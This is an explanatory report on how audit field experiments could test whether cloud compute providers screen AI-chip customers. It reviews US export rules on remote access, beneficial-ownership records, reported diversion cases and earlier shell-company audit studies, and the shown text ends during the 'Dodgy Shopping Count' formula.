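# Measuring cloud compute providers' know-your-customer compliance with audit field experiments

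## What is customer screening in cloud computing, and what is an audit experiment?

Know-your-customer (KYC) screening is how a business establishes who a buyer is, who owns it and what risk it poses, before or while serving it. The practice comes from banking, where governments require it to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. Governments increasingly expect the same of compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, especially the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). An audit experiment tests whether firms actually screen their customers. Researchers approach many firms as an ordinary buyer would, randomly vary some fact about the buyer, and record what each firm asks for and what it offers. They have run such experiments on banks and on firms that sell ready-made companies, but nobody appears to have published one on compute providers.

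### How computing power is rented

Advanced AI models run on chips housed by the tens of thousands in data centres. Few developers can pay for a data centre up front, so many rent access to the chips instead, as Heim, Fist and colleagues explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). The customer logs in over the internet, runs its own software on the chips and pays by the hour.

Customers can buy cloud computing in several ways. The quickest is self-service, where the buyer opens an account on a website, enters an email address and a payment card, picks a machine and starts it, often without dealing with staff. Larger orders usually go through a sales team. The buyer says how many chips it wants, which model and for how long, and the two sides negotiate a contract. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of providers by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists contract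 terms from one month to three years. A buyer can also use a reseller, which rents capacity in someone else's data centre and sells it on, or a marketplace, which offers machines from many owners, sometimes one machine at a time.

Buyers cannot always tell which of these they are dealing with. When Nanos and colleagues looked up who owned the internet addresses of machines they had rented from smaller providers, the owner was in many cases a much larger cloud company. This matters for screening because the company that owns the chips may know only the reseller, and the reseller may be the only one in contact with the person using them.

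There is also no agreed count of providers. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), the next edition of the same rating, tracks 323, up from 209 a year earlier, and reviews 77. A market directory, Viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud 2026 Q3* (2026), lists 588 operators that rent out GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). It classes 375 as running their own infrastructure, 76 as resellers and 32 as marketplaces, and leaves 105 unclassified. These are the directory's own figures and probably rest on a looser definition of a provider, but well-known providers are still a small part of the market by number, if not by volume.

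### Why governments care who the customer is

One reason is export control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that a Chinese organisation did not need to own a restricted chip if it could use one through the cloud. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule intended to stop buyers from getting round the existing restrictions by computing remotely in data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the test under the rule is where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, which a billing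 address does not establish.

Commercial pressure on cloud providers to screen their customers has followed legal pressure. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that cited two unnamed people. According to that report, companies that sell Nvidia's chips had told specialist GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. A provider can honestly accept that condition only if it knows who owns its customers.

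The other reason is safety. Training the most powerful models takes a huge amount of computing power, so a government that can see who is renting it can tell early who might be building something dangerous. Egan and Heim list automated cyberattacks and help with biological weapons among the dangers. They also argue that rented computing power is easier to regulate than chips that are sold, because a provider can see how much each customer uses and cut off access at any moment, while an exported chip can't be recalled. This argument assumes that the provider knows who its customers are.

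### What screening involves, and which buyers are hard to screen

Egan and Heim use bank rules as a model for what a provider might collect. This would include the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and directors, as well as the full names, dates of birth, nationalities and government identity document numbers of the people who own or control it. The provider would then check these details against official registers, ask what the computing power is for, and keep watching for use that does not fit the answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the process more briefly as verifying the customer's identity, including its beneficial ownership, key personnel and stated purpose. In the US, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) made "rigorous" KYC procedures against unauthorised remote access one condition for exporting certain chips to China.

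The beneficial owner is the real person who owns or controls a company, rather than an agent or nominee who signs for them. The cutoff for ownership or control is partly a matter of convention. The US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim use covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25 percent of it.

A shell company is a legally registered company with no substantive business. It can hold a bank account, own property, sign contracts and sue, and plenty of shell companies serve lawful ends. Corporate service providers are firms that form and sell companies for clients. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports that these firms can set up a shell company within days or even hours, often for less than a few thousand dollars. If the provider never asks the client for proof of identity, nobody can later trace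 the company to its owner.

Such a buyer is hard for a compute provider to screen. A company formed last month can produce a genuine certificate of incorporation, a genuine registered address and a working payment card, but these only prove that the company exists, not who is behind it. The provider can check an established firm's published accounts, staff, past suppliers and press coverage. A new firm has little of this to check, so the provider has to ask who owns it and then verify the answer. Even authorities often find it very difficult to identify the person who truly controls a company, especially when the arrangement spans several countries, according to *Guidance on Transparency and Beneficial Ownership* from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

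Compute providers already hold a good deal of information about their customers. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and found that they typically collect names, email addresses, card details and login IP addresses, among other things. But customers can falsify much of this. Heim and colleagues think that catching a well-funded buyer who is hiding may take the sort of investigation banks reserve for their riskiest clients, which can extend to commissioning intelligence reports on a client's owners.

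Most new companies are presumably legitimate, and a young AI firm with fresh investment and no track record is exactly the customer a GPU cloud wants, so refusing them all wouldn't work either. The provider has to screen unknown buyers more carefully without turning them away, which takes staff time and may lose sales. Whether providers do this is an empirical question.

### Why the providers' own word does not settle it

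Cloud compute providers' own accounts of how they screen customers may be unreliable. Social scientists who study discrimination face the same problem, since few employers will tell an interviewer that they turn down applicants because of race. Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, describes audits as a tool for cases where surveys and interviews induce "social desirability bias", the tendency to give the answer that reflects well on oneself. Besides hurting its reputation, a compute provider that admits to weak checks could draw the attention of a regulator or lose its chip supply. Even a sincere answer may be wrong, because a compliance manager may not know that the sales team skips a procedure when a large order comes in.

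Published policies have a similar defect, because they record what a company intends or what the law requires of it, which may differ from what it does. Egan and Heim recount that few US banks complied with the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

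Outside assessors award security certificates, but these don't show whether a provider screens its customers. The two that GPU clouds most often hold, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, concern how a company protects its own systems and its customers' data. A provider could hold both and still rent to anyone with a valid card. The criteria that Nanos and colleagues used for their 2025 rating include having one of these certificates and being easy to join, but not whether the provider checks who its customers are.

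The same rating shows how firms change their behavior when they know a test is coming. SemiAnalysis sent its criteria to the providers it worked with on August 6, 2025, before testing their services. Nanos and colleagues believe that many providers then delayed handing over their machines for weeks while they rushed to meet the criteria. Some installed a standard job-scheduling program for the first time about a week before the test, and others patched critical security holes they had just learned about from the raters. These changes were good for customers, but a rater who wants to measure a provider's normal behavior should not announce the test in advance.

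Inspecting a provider's records is a stronger check than any of these, but it relies on the customer list being accurate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate how much computing each customer has used and report the totals to BIS or to accredited auditors twice a year. Providers would multiply a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the seconds of activity, and the number of chips. This gives a total for each name on the list, so if one person rents through three shell companies, the records show three customers with modest usage. The paper notes that a buyer could also spread its work over several providers, and suggests that providers share information.

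### How an audit experiment works

An audit experiment tests how firms respond to a buyer, rather than relying on what they say they do. The method comes from research on discrimination. Since the 1960s, researchers have sent employers and landlords matched applicants who differ only in a trait such as race, and compared the responses. Gaddis and DiRago count hundreds of these audits in housing alone and write that they have consistently uncovered discrimination.

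In a study of KYC screening, an approach is one enquiry or purchase attempt made to one provider, and the buyer profile is the set of buyer features that the researcher varies. To test the effect of company age, for example, the researcher prepares two versions of an enquiry. Both request the same number of chips for the same period at the same budget, but one comes from a company five years old and the other from a company formed last month. The researcher then randomly assigns one version to each provider.

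Random assignment lets the experiment isolate a cause, which ordinary records can't do. Suppose a regulator obtained real sales files and found that new companies faced fewer identity checks than old ones. Providers might be careless with new companies, or new companies might shop at cheaper providers, which check nobody. The experiment randomly assigns each provider to receive an inquiry from a new or an old company, so careful and careless providers, large and small, are split roughly evenly between the two groups. If the replies still differ by more than chance would produce, the company's age must be the cause.

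The experiment shows that the feature changed the replies, but not how the provider interpreted that feature. A salesperson may see a one-month-old company as a risk, or as a customer unlikely to pay. Stating the same budget in both versions removes some of this doubt, but probably not all of it.

Audits of firms come in two main forms. In a correspondence audit, the researcher sends written enquiries and records the replies, without buying anything. This is cheap enough to repeat across hundreds of firms and suits providers that sell through a sales team, but it covers only the start of the sales process. A provider that asks nothing in its first email may ask a great deal before signing a contract. In a mystery-shopper audit, a tester goes through sign-up and purchase as an ordinary buyer. This takes more time and money per provider, but it is the only way to observe a self-service website,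 which may have nobody to write to and may check buyers only when they pay or ask for more chips.

Either form yields two separate results: a rate, which is how often firms screen, and an effect, which is how much their behaviour changes when the buyer looks riskier. The effect is also called risk sensitivity. Findley and colleagues examined both in their study of corporate service providers, asking how far the firms complied with international standards and whether compliance changed in response to risk.

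Let p(new) be the share of providers that ask a newly formed company to prove its beneficial owner's identity, and p(old) the share that ask this of an established one. The effect is the difference, p(new) − p(old). Suppose 400 providers are contacted, 200 with each version of the enquiry. If 100 ask the new company for proof and 60 ask the established one, the rates are 50% and 30%, and the effect is 20 percentage points.

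If 190 out of 200 had asked in each case, the effect would be zero, and there would be little cause for worry because nearly everyone screens every buyer. The effect would also be zero if only 10 out of 200 had asked in each case, but an anonymous buyer could then rent almost anywhere. Readers need the rates as well as the effect to distinguish these two markets.

A rate alone can also mislead. Pooling all 400 replies in the first example gives 40%, but the researcher chose that mix of buyers, half of them new companies, and the providers' real customers may be quite different. The pooled rate also doesn't show whether providers check the buyers who most need checking. Bank rules require banks to identify every customer and to look harder at the risky ones. A researcher can test the first duty with a rate but needs an effect to test the second.

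## What must compute providers check about their buyers, and what do they check now?

Researchers need a rule to measure compliance against, and the rules for compute providers are patchy. In 2024 the US government proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, but it does not appear to have finalized the proposal. A different rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires a licence when advanced chips serve certain foreign-owned companies on a large scale. To comply, a provider must find out who owns its customers, but the rule does not seem to specify which documents to collect. The public evidence on what providers actually check consists mostly of sign-up pages and press investigations.

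### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

US know-your-customer policy for cloud providers began as a response to foreign hackers, who would rent American servers, use them briefly and abandon them before investigators could trace who had paid. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to require US providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The term covers rented servers, storage and networks on which customers run software they choose, so it includes rented AI chips.

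Commerce published a draft rule three years later, on January 29, 2024. It would have required each US provider to write and run a customer identification programme, and to ensure that its foreign resellers ran one too. The provider would first determine whether a prospective customer was foreign and, if so, collect the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to log in. If the customer was a company, the provider would also identify its beneficial owners, using the same test as US bank rules. The provider would have to verify all this information, have a procedure for customers it could not verify, and certify the programme to Commerce every year.

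The draft would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. That duty was based on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty but not for the identification duty, which rests on the 2021 order. However, no final version of the identification rule seems to have been issued. A researcher could still use the draft as a list of things a careful provider might ask, but it would be wrong to call a provider non-compliant for asking less.

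### A narrower scheme, and the objections to both

The draft set no minimum rental size, so a foreign student renting a small web server would have gone through the same identification as a company renting a thousand AI chips. A few months earlier, Egan and Heim had proposed KYC duties only above a threshold of computing power. The government would set the threshold to catch developers of the most powerful models and adjust it as the technology changed. Above it, providers would verify customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to design the scheme with industry and seek matching rules abroad, since customers could avoid the checks by renting in another country.

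Trade associations of cloud and hosting companies objected to the Commerce draft mainly because of its cost and breadth. A large cloud company already employs compliance staff, but a GPU cloud with twenty employees may have none, and foreign customers might move to competitors that the rule did not cover. Requiring checks only above a threshold number of chips addresses much of this, because few customers rent hundreds of chips at once, and those who do usually negotiate a contract with a salesperson, who can ask for ownership documents. But a threshold also encourages buyers to split an order among several companies they control. To notice the split, the provider needs ownership information about all of those companies, so it has to check some of the small customers that the threshold was meant to exempt.

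The privacy objection is that a store of passport scans and login addresses attracts thieves, and that governments may demand it for purposes unrelated to AI. Some people, such as journalists and dissidents, have lawful reasons to rent a server without giving their names. EU data-protection law also requires a company to have a legal ground for collecting personal data and to collect no more than it needs. Egan and Heim's scheme would be less intrusive because it would cover few customers and would not require the provider to read what they run. Providers already hold most of the other details, so the added intrusion would come mostly from collecting identity documents and information about owners.

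Critics of KYC also doubt that it works, since a determined criminal can use a stolen identity while honest customers have to do the paperwork. This is a serious objection to relying on identification alone. It is a weaker objection to the export rules, because the buyer of concern there is often a real company that has real accounts and is not particularly trying to hide its parent company.

### How export control came to cover rented chips

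For years US export law did not restrict such buyers. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014. It reasoned that an export means sending something across a border, such as a machine or software, and a customer who logs in to a machine abroad receives neither. This left the gap that Egan and Heim pointed out.

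In May 2025 BIS began to qualify its position. It issued guidance on "red flags" that should make a seller of advanced chips look harder at a buyer. One was a customer with no history of buying such chips before October 2022, when the US controls began. Another was a data centre that could not confirm it had the power and cooling to run the machines it was ordering. In a companion statement on renting, BIS said a provider might need a licence if it knew that a customer headquartered in China would use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Neither document told providers to identify every customer.

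In January 2026, BIS introduced a more explicit KYC requirement for a small class of exports. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The applicant must describe to BIS the recipient's KYC procedures for preventing remote access by military users and other prohibited parties. It must also list any intended remote customers that are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will transfer models trained on the chips to undisclosed parties without permission.

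The same rule requires an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale to confirm, before export, that the chips perform as the application describes, but it requires no such test of the KYC procedures. BIS says it will confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", which would presumably allow it to test the procedures. But the applicant only has to obtain and submit a description of them, which is a weak form of assurance.

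In later guidance, Commerce said it would enforce licence requirements for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, even if they were located elsewhere, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had. Under this guidance, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to receive chips, but a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could still buy them and rent them to that subsidiary. The November 2026 rule closes much of this gap.

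### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule is an "interim final rule", so it took effect on publication and the public comments afterwards. BIS said in its announcement that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

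The rule attaches the condition to the chip and still does not treat renting as an export. Morrison Foerster explain that anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced chip, or transfers one within a country, needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

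The licence requirement also applies to chips a data centre already owns if their use changes after the original export, for instance when an operator that has served only local firms begins to serve a large Chinese customer. Compute providers therefore have to consider this rule about chip sales every time they sign a big contract.

#### The threshold, in chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts. Manufacturers often advertise a doubled speed for data that contain many zeros, but TPP does not include this doubling.

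Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The same calculation from the manufacturers' specifications gives these figures for other common chips.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
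| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 8 | 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |

H100s usually come eight to a server, so the threshold of 758 is about 95 servers. That is a major contract for a small GPU cloud but a modest one for a large cloud company. It is also far too few chips to train a leading model in a reasonable time. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a training run. The export rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the kind of safety scheme Egan and Heim had in mind.

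It is less clear whose computing power a provider should add up. Morrison Foerster describe a threshold on the power a data centre provides to "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests a total over all of them. Wiley describe power provided to "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each. A data centre that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups would be over the threshold on the first reading, with 1,000 chips, but far below it on the second. If the total counts, a provider needs to know the ultimate parent of even its smaller customers, because any of them could push the total over the threshold. Morrison Foerster single out how to calculate the total as something companies should comment on.

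Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work among data centres that share resources and balance work as one system, because the rule counts these "linked" facilities together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power that serves customers from the listed countries separate from the rest. To do that, an operator must first sort its customers by where they are headquartered.

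#### Headquarters, parents and owners

The headquarters test covers the ultimate parent of the company that signs the contract. For example, a firm registered in Singapore, with an office and bank account there, counts as Chinese if it belongs to a Hong Kong holding company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen.

The test nonetheless differs from identifying a beneficial owner, because it concerns where companies are headquartered, and a beneficial owner is always a person. If a Chinese citizen living in London owns and runs a London firm directly, the firm has no parent company, so the test would seem not to require a licence even if the provider identifies the owner correctly. A provider could also collect a director's passport and miss a parent company in Shenzhen. An audit of compliance with this rule would have to check whether providers ask about corporate parents as well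 as whether they request identity documents.

#### What it means to "know"

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which US export regulations define more broadly than everyday speech. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A provider that notices a Shenzhen telephone number, a Chinese-language contract and payment from a Hong Kong holding company, and then deliberately avoids asking about ownership, may well have "knowledge" under this definition.

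Under the definition, a seller who didn't know the truth about a customer is not always guilty. BIS's guidance tells exporters that they have no duty to verify what a customer tells them unless there are red flags or the regulations expressly require it. Under that guidance, a provider could ask each large customer where its ultimate parent is headquartered and accept a plausible answer without checking it.

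#### Identification, or only a licence?

Accounts differ on whether the new rule goes further. The news aggregator V³ Aware calls it an "end-user ID rule" that makes overseas data centres identify their users. Morrison Foerster and Wiley both present the central provision as a licence requirement, and BIS's announcement does not mention customer identification. But Johnson quotes a sentence from the rule stating that data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories "are required to perform robust due diligence on their customers". The sentence extends this due diligence to direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries, and describes it as part of complying with the new control.

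The rule probably assumes that providers identify their customers, but does not require them to. The due-diligence sentence makes it hard for a provider to argue that it had no reason to ask, and its language about ownership and control is broader than the headquarters test. But the law firms' accounts of the provision describe nothing like the 2024 draft's list of items to collect, verification procedures or yearly certificate. A provider that asks nothing takes a legal risk, but it breaks the rule only if chips end up serving a covered customer above the threshold without a licence. An audit could therefore measure whether providers do the checking that the rule depends on, but a provider's failure to ask a question would not by itself show that it had broken the rule.

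#### Deadlines and existing customers

Data centres that provided significant computing power to covered companies before publication have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to companies that depend on American chips. BIS accepts comments until January 19, 2027, so it could receive proposals to change the threshold or counting method before the licence deadline. Providers measured during this period would still be rewriting their procedures.

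The rule does not settle whether past rentals were legal. Wiley thinks that before November 2026, US export controls did not prohibit data centres from giving remote access to customers in restricted countries. Morrison Foerster says the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data-centre projects that served such customers.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Johnson, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being sent on elsewhere. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can qualify for an exclusion if the exporter reports the transaction.

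### Which ownership records a provider can consult

US public records offer little help to a provider that wants to verify a customer's parent company or owners. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small US companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that fights money laundering. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving the requirement only for foreign companies that register to do business there. The exemption mattered less to compute providers because they never had access to the database of these reports. Law enforcement could use it, and banks could with the customer's consent. State company registers generally confirm that a company exists and name an agent for legal papers, but most do not name its owners.

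Some other countries publish more. The United Kingdom has a free register of the people who own more than 25 percent of a company or otherwise control it, and since November 2025 has been phasing in identity checks on the people listed. EU countries keep similar registers, but the EU's highest court struck down general public access in 2022, and outsiders now have to show a legitimate interest. A business about to deal with a company may qualify if it wants to avoid a connection with money laundering, but it is doubtful that complying with American export law would count. Singapore and China collect ownership information but do not make it public.

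For the headquarters test, the most useful free source may be the global database of legal entity identifiers, the codes that companies need to trade in many financial markets. Its records list a company's direct and ultimate parents if those parents consolidate its accounts. But many young companies have no code, and a company can decline to name a parent on certain grounds. For a newly formed firm, the provider mostly has to rely on documents from the customer, such as a chart of the corporate group and a list of shareholders, and check the companies named there country by country.

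Banks, whose practice Egan and Heim took as a model, may soon have to verify owners less often. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reports that on the day the compute rule took effect, FinCEN proposed letting banks decide, based on risk, whether to verify the beneficial owners of new company accounts, which they must now do by default. Comments on that proposal are also due by January 19, 2027. If it becomes final, a compute provider could fairly object to a standard that made it verify every corporate customer's owners when a bank did not have to. The change would not affect the case for checking riskier customers more closely.

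Another pending rule would require chip sellers to find out who owns a customer, as well as check the customer's name against the official list of restricted companies. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies, such as those it blacklists for supplying foreign militaries, to any firm in which they hold at least half the shares. It suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027.

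### Rules outside the United States

The EU and the United Kingdom do not appear to have a general KYC duty for compute providers. The EU's AI Act puts its main obligations on companies that develop or use AI systems, not on those that rent out chips. Sanctions law in both places forbids providers from serving listed people and companies, which gives them a reason to screen customers' names, but it does not prescribe how to identify an unknown start-up.

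China goes further in identifying users. Its Cybersecurity Law has required people to register under their real names for internet access and various online services since 2017, and Chinese cloud companies generally verify a customer's identity document or business licence before selling anything. This shows that identification at sign-up is technically feasible on a large scale, but it is poor evidence of whether privacy-minded customers elsewhere would accept it.

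Singapore has so far relied on general criminal law. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the machines. A case like this can punish a buyer for lying, but it doesn't address suppliers' failure to ask who the end user is.

### What providers are known to check

Self-service providers generally require an email address and a payment card to sign up, and often a phone number that can receive a code. Large cloud companies commonly also restrict access to AI chips. A new account may start with a quota of zero for the most powerful machines, so the customer has to request an increase and sometimes explain what it is for. Providers use these limits to prevent unpaid bills and ration scarce chips. The limits may also help identify a suspicious buyer, but a customer with money and a sensible project can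 get an increase without revealing its owner.

For larger orders, providers check buyers through calls, emails and contract drafts that outsiders do not see. A sales team may well ask for a corporate chart or check the customer's name against a sanctions database, and it has had strong reasons to do both since November 2026. No published study appears to have tested directly whether sales teams make these checks.

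The remaining evidence is a handful of cases that journalists have uncovered. In August 2024, Reuters found Chinese public tender documents in which universities and research institutes sought access to restricted chips through American cloud services. One university had paid the equivalent of about $28,000 for access through an account supplied by a Chinese intermediary. The cloud provider's direct customer was the intermediary, so even a perfect identity check would not have revealed the university unless the provider also asked whom the intermediary was buying for.

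In a second case, nobody seems to have hidden anything. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai AI company was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in an Indonesian data centre. An Indonesian telecommunications company had bought them with this customer in mind. Better KYC screening would have changed nothing at the time, because the parties knew who the customer was and the law, as Wiley read it, allowed the rental. At the B200's rating, the chips total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the new threshold, and the same arrangement would need a licence today.

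The largest reported case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese firms get around the export controls. Johnson cites later reports that its deals with Nvidia totalled $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had looked into the company and found no reason to believe chips had been diverted. These remain allegations, but they raise the separate questions of whether Megaspeed's suppliers established who was behind it and whether Megaspeed established who was behind its own customers.

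Such cases prove that restricted buyers have reached advanced chips through intermediaries and overseas data centres, but not how often providers let this happen. Reporters look for completed deals, and a sale lost because the provider asked an unknown buyer for proof of ownership leaves no tender document or shipping record. Several of the known rentals were also probably lawful at the time, so counting them all as screening failures would be a mistake.

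## What did the shell-company audits do and find?

Between 2007 and 2021, researchers repeatedly asked corporate service providers to sell them a shell company and recorded which documents the providers asked for. Anonymous companies were fairly easy to get. In about half of the replies in the largest experiment, the provider offered a company without asking for certified photo identification, and in 22 percent the provider offered one without asking for any identification. Providers in tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries. When a customer looked riskier, providers changed their behaviour less than they are meant to under anti-money-laundering rules, though some published claims about this are stronger than the figures support.

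### One researcher's attempts to buy

Sharman (2010) did the first study, *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, alone and under his own name. He wrote to 54 providers in 22 countries, which he found through magazine advertisements, a trade directory and Google. His email stressed confidentiality and low taxes, and it described an international consultancy project because consultancy fees are a common cover story for illicit payments. He corresponded with each provider until he knew which identity documents, if any, it required.

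Forty-five providers gave a usable reply. Of these, 28 asked for official identification, typically a notarised copy of the applicant's passport, and 17 would form a company for anyone with a credit card and a postal address. Of the 17 providers in member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which are mainly rich, 13 asked for no identification, including all four in the United States. Only 4 of the 28 providers in offshore centres asked for none.

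Sharman then asked the 17 lax providers for a bank account to go with the company. Twelve now required notarised identification, and five would accept an uncertified copy. He also bought a few companies to complete the process. A bank in Cyprus demanded a notarised passport copy, a bank reference, a utility bill and a long questionnaire to open an account for one registered in the Seychelles. One of the five largest American banks opened an account for a company registered in Nevada after seeing a plain scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address.

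The gap between 13 of 17 and 4 of 28 is too wide to attribute to chance, but Sharman picked the firms himself and included only four American providers. He also sent every firm much the same letter, so he could measure how often they screened buyers but not whether they would have screened a riskier buyer more carefully.

### How Global Shell Games worked

To test both, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries for *Global Shell Games*. Most countries keep no list of such firms, so the team searched Google for "company formation", "business law" and similar terms in every country. Nearly half the firms they found, 1,785, were American. They ran a separate experiment on 1,722 of these and put the other 63 in an international sample with the firms from other countries. Providers generally received two emails, at least three months apart.

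Each email came from one of 21 invented consultants and said he wanted to set up a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his business confidential. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would need. The team randomly assigned everything else in the email. In the baseline version, which the team called the placebo, the consultant lived in one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand.

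Two versions made him look riskier. In the corruption version, he came from one of eight countries with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan or Guinea, and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a Lebanese, Pakistani, Palestinian or Yemeni citizen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities.

Other versions kept the low-risk consultant and added a sentence or two. He might mention that the FATF requires identification, that breaking its standards could bring legal penalties, or, in the American sample, that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, enforces disclosure. He might instead offer to pay extra for confidentiality. The twelve versions also included one from an American customer and one that appealed to the provider's wish to do the right thing.

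If a provider did not reply within about a week, the team wrote again, and if the reply did not mention documents, the team asked about them specifically. Two people coded every reply separately, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. A reply counted as compliant if the provider wanted a notarised or certified copy of a government photo identity document, and as partially compliant if it wanted weaker identification. It counted as non-compliant, or an "unscreened offer", if the provider would sell the company without proof of the owner's identity. The other outcomes were refusal and no reply.

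### How many providers asked for proof

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on the same project, gives the fullest breakdown. The last column below is calculated from its counts.

| Outcome | Emails | Share of all emails | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | 61% | – |
| Refusal | 747 | 10% | 27% |
| Offer, with certified or uncertified identification | 1,418 | 20% | 51% |
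| Unscreened offer | 616 | 9% | 22% |

The 1,418 offers that required identification split almost evenly between certified and uncertified documents. The uncertified and unscreened offers together made up 48 percent of replies, which Findley and colleagues report as their first finding. In a blog post also called *Global Shell Games*, Sharman rounds this figure to a half and the unscreened share to a quarter.

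In the other half of the replies, providers either met the standard by asking for the right documents or refused service. Only about a quarter of all replies met the standard. Some providers refused because they suspected a scam, but others may have been too busy. In Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016), Sharman writes that about half the firms that replied asked for the proper documents, but this is true only if refusals are counted as requests for documents.

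American providers left 77 percent of emails unanswered, compared with 49 percent in the international sample, but 41.5 percent of those that did reply made an unscreened offer, compared with 16.5 percent internationally. Only ten replies in the American sample asked for certified identification. However, the United States did not license or regulate these firms, so many of them were probably not breaking any law. The researchers measured compliance with the FATF's standard, which binds governments and applies to firms only through national law.

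### The Dodgy Shopping Count

Findley and colleagues turn the rate of unscreened offers into what they call the Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of providers a customer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. If p is the share of all approaches that end in an unscreened offer, then

count = 1 ÷ p

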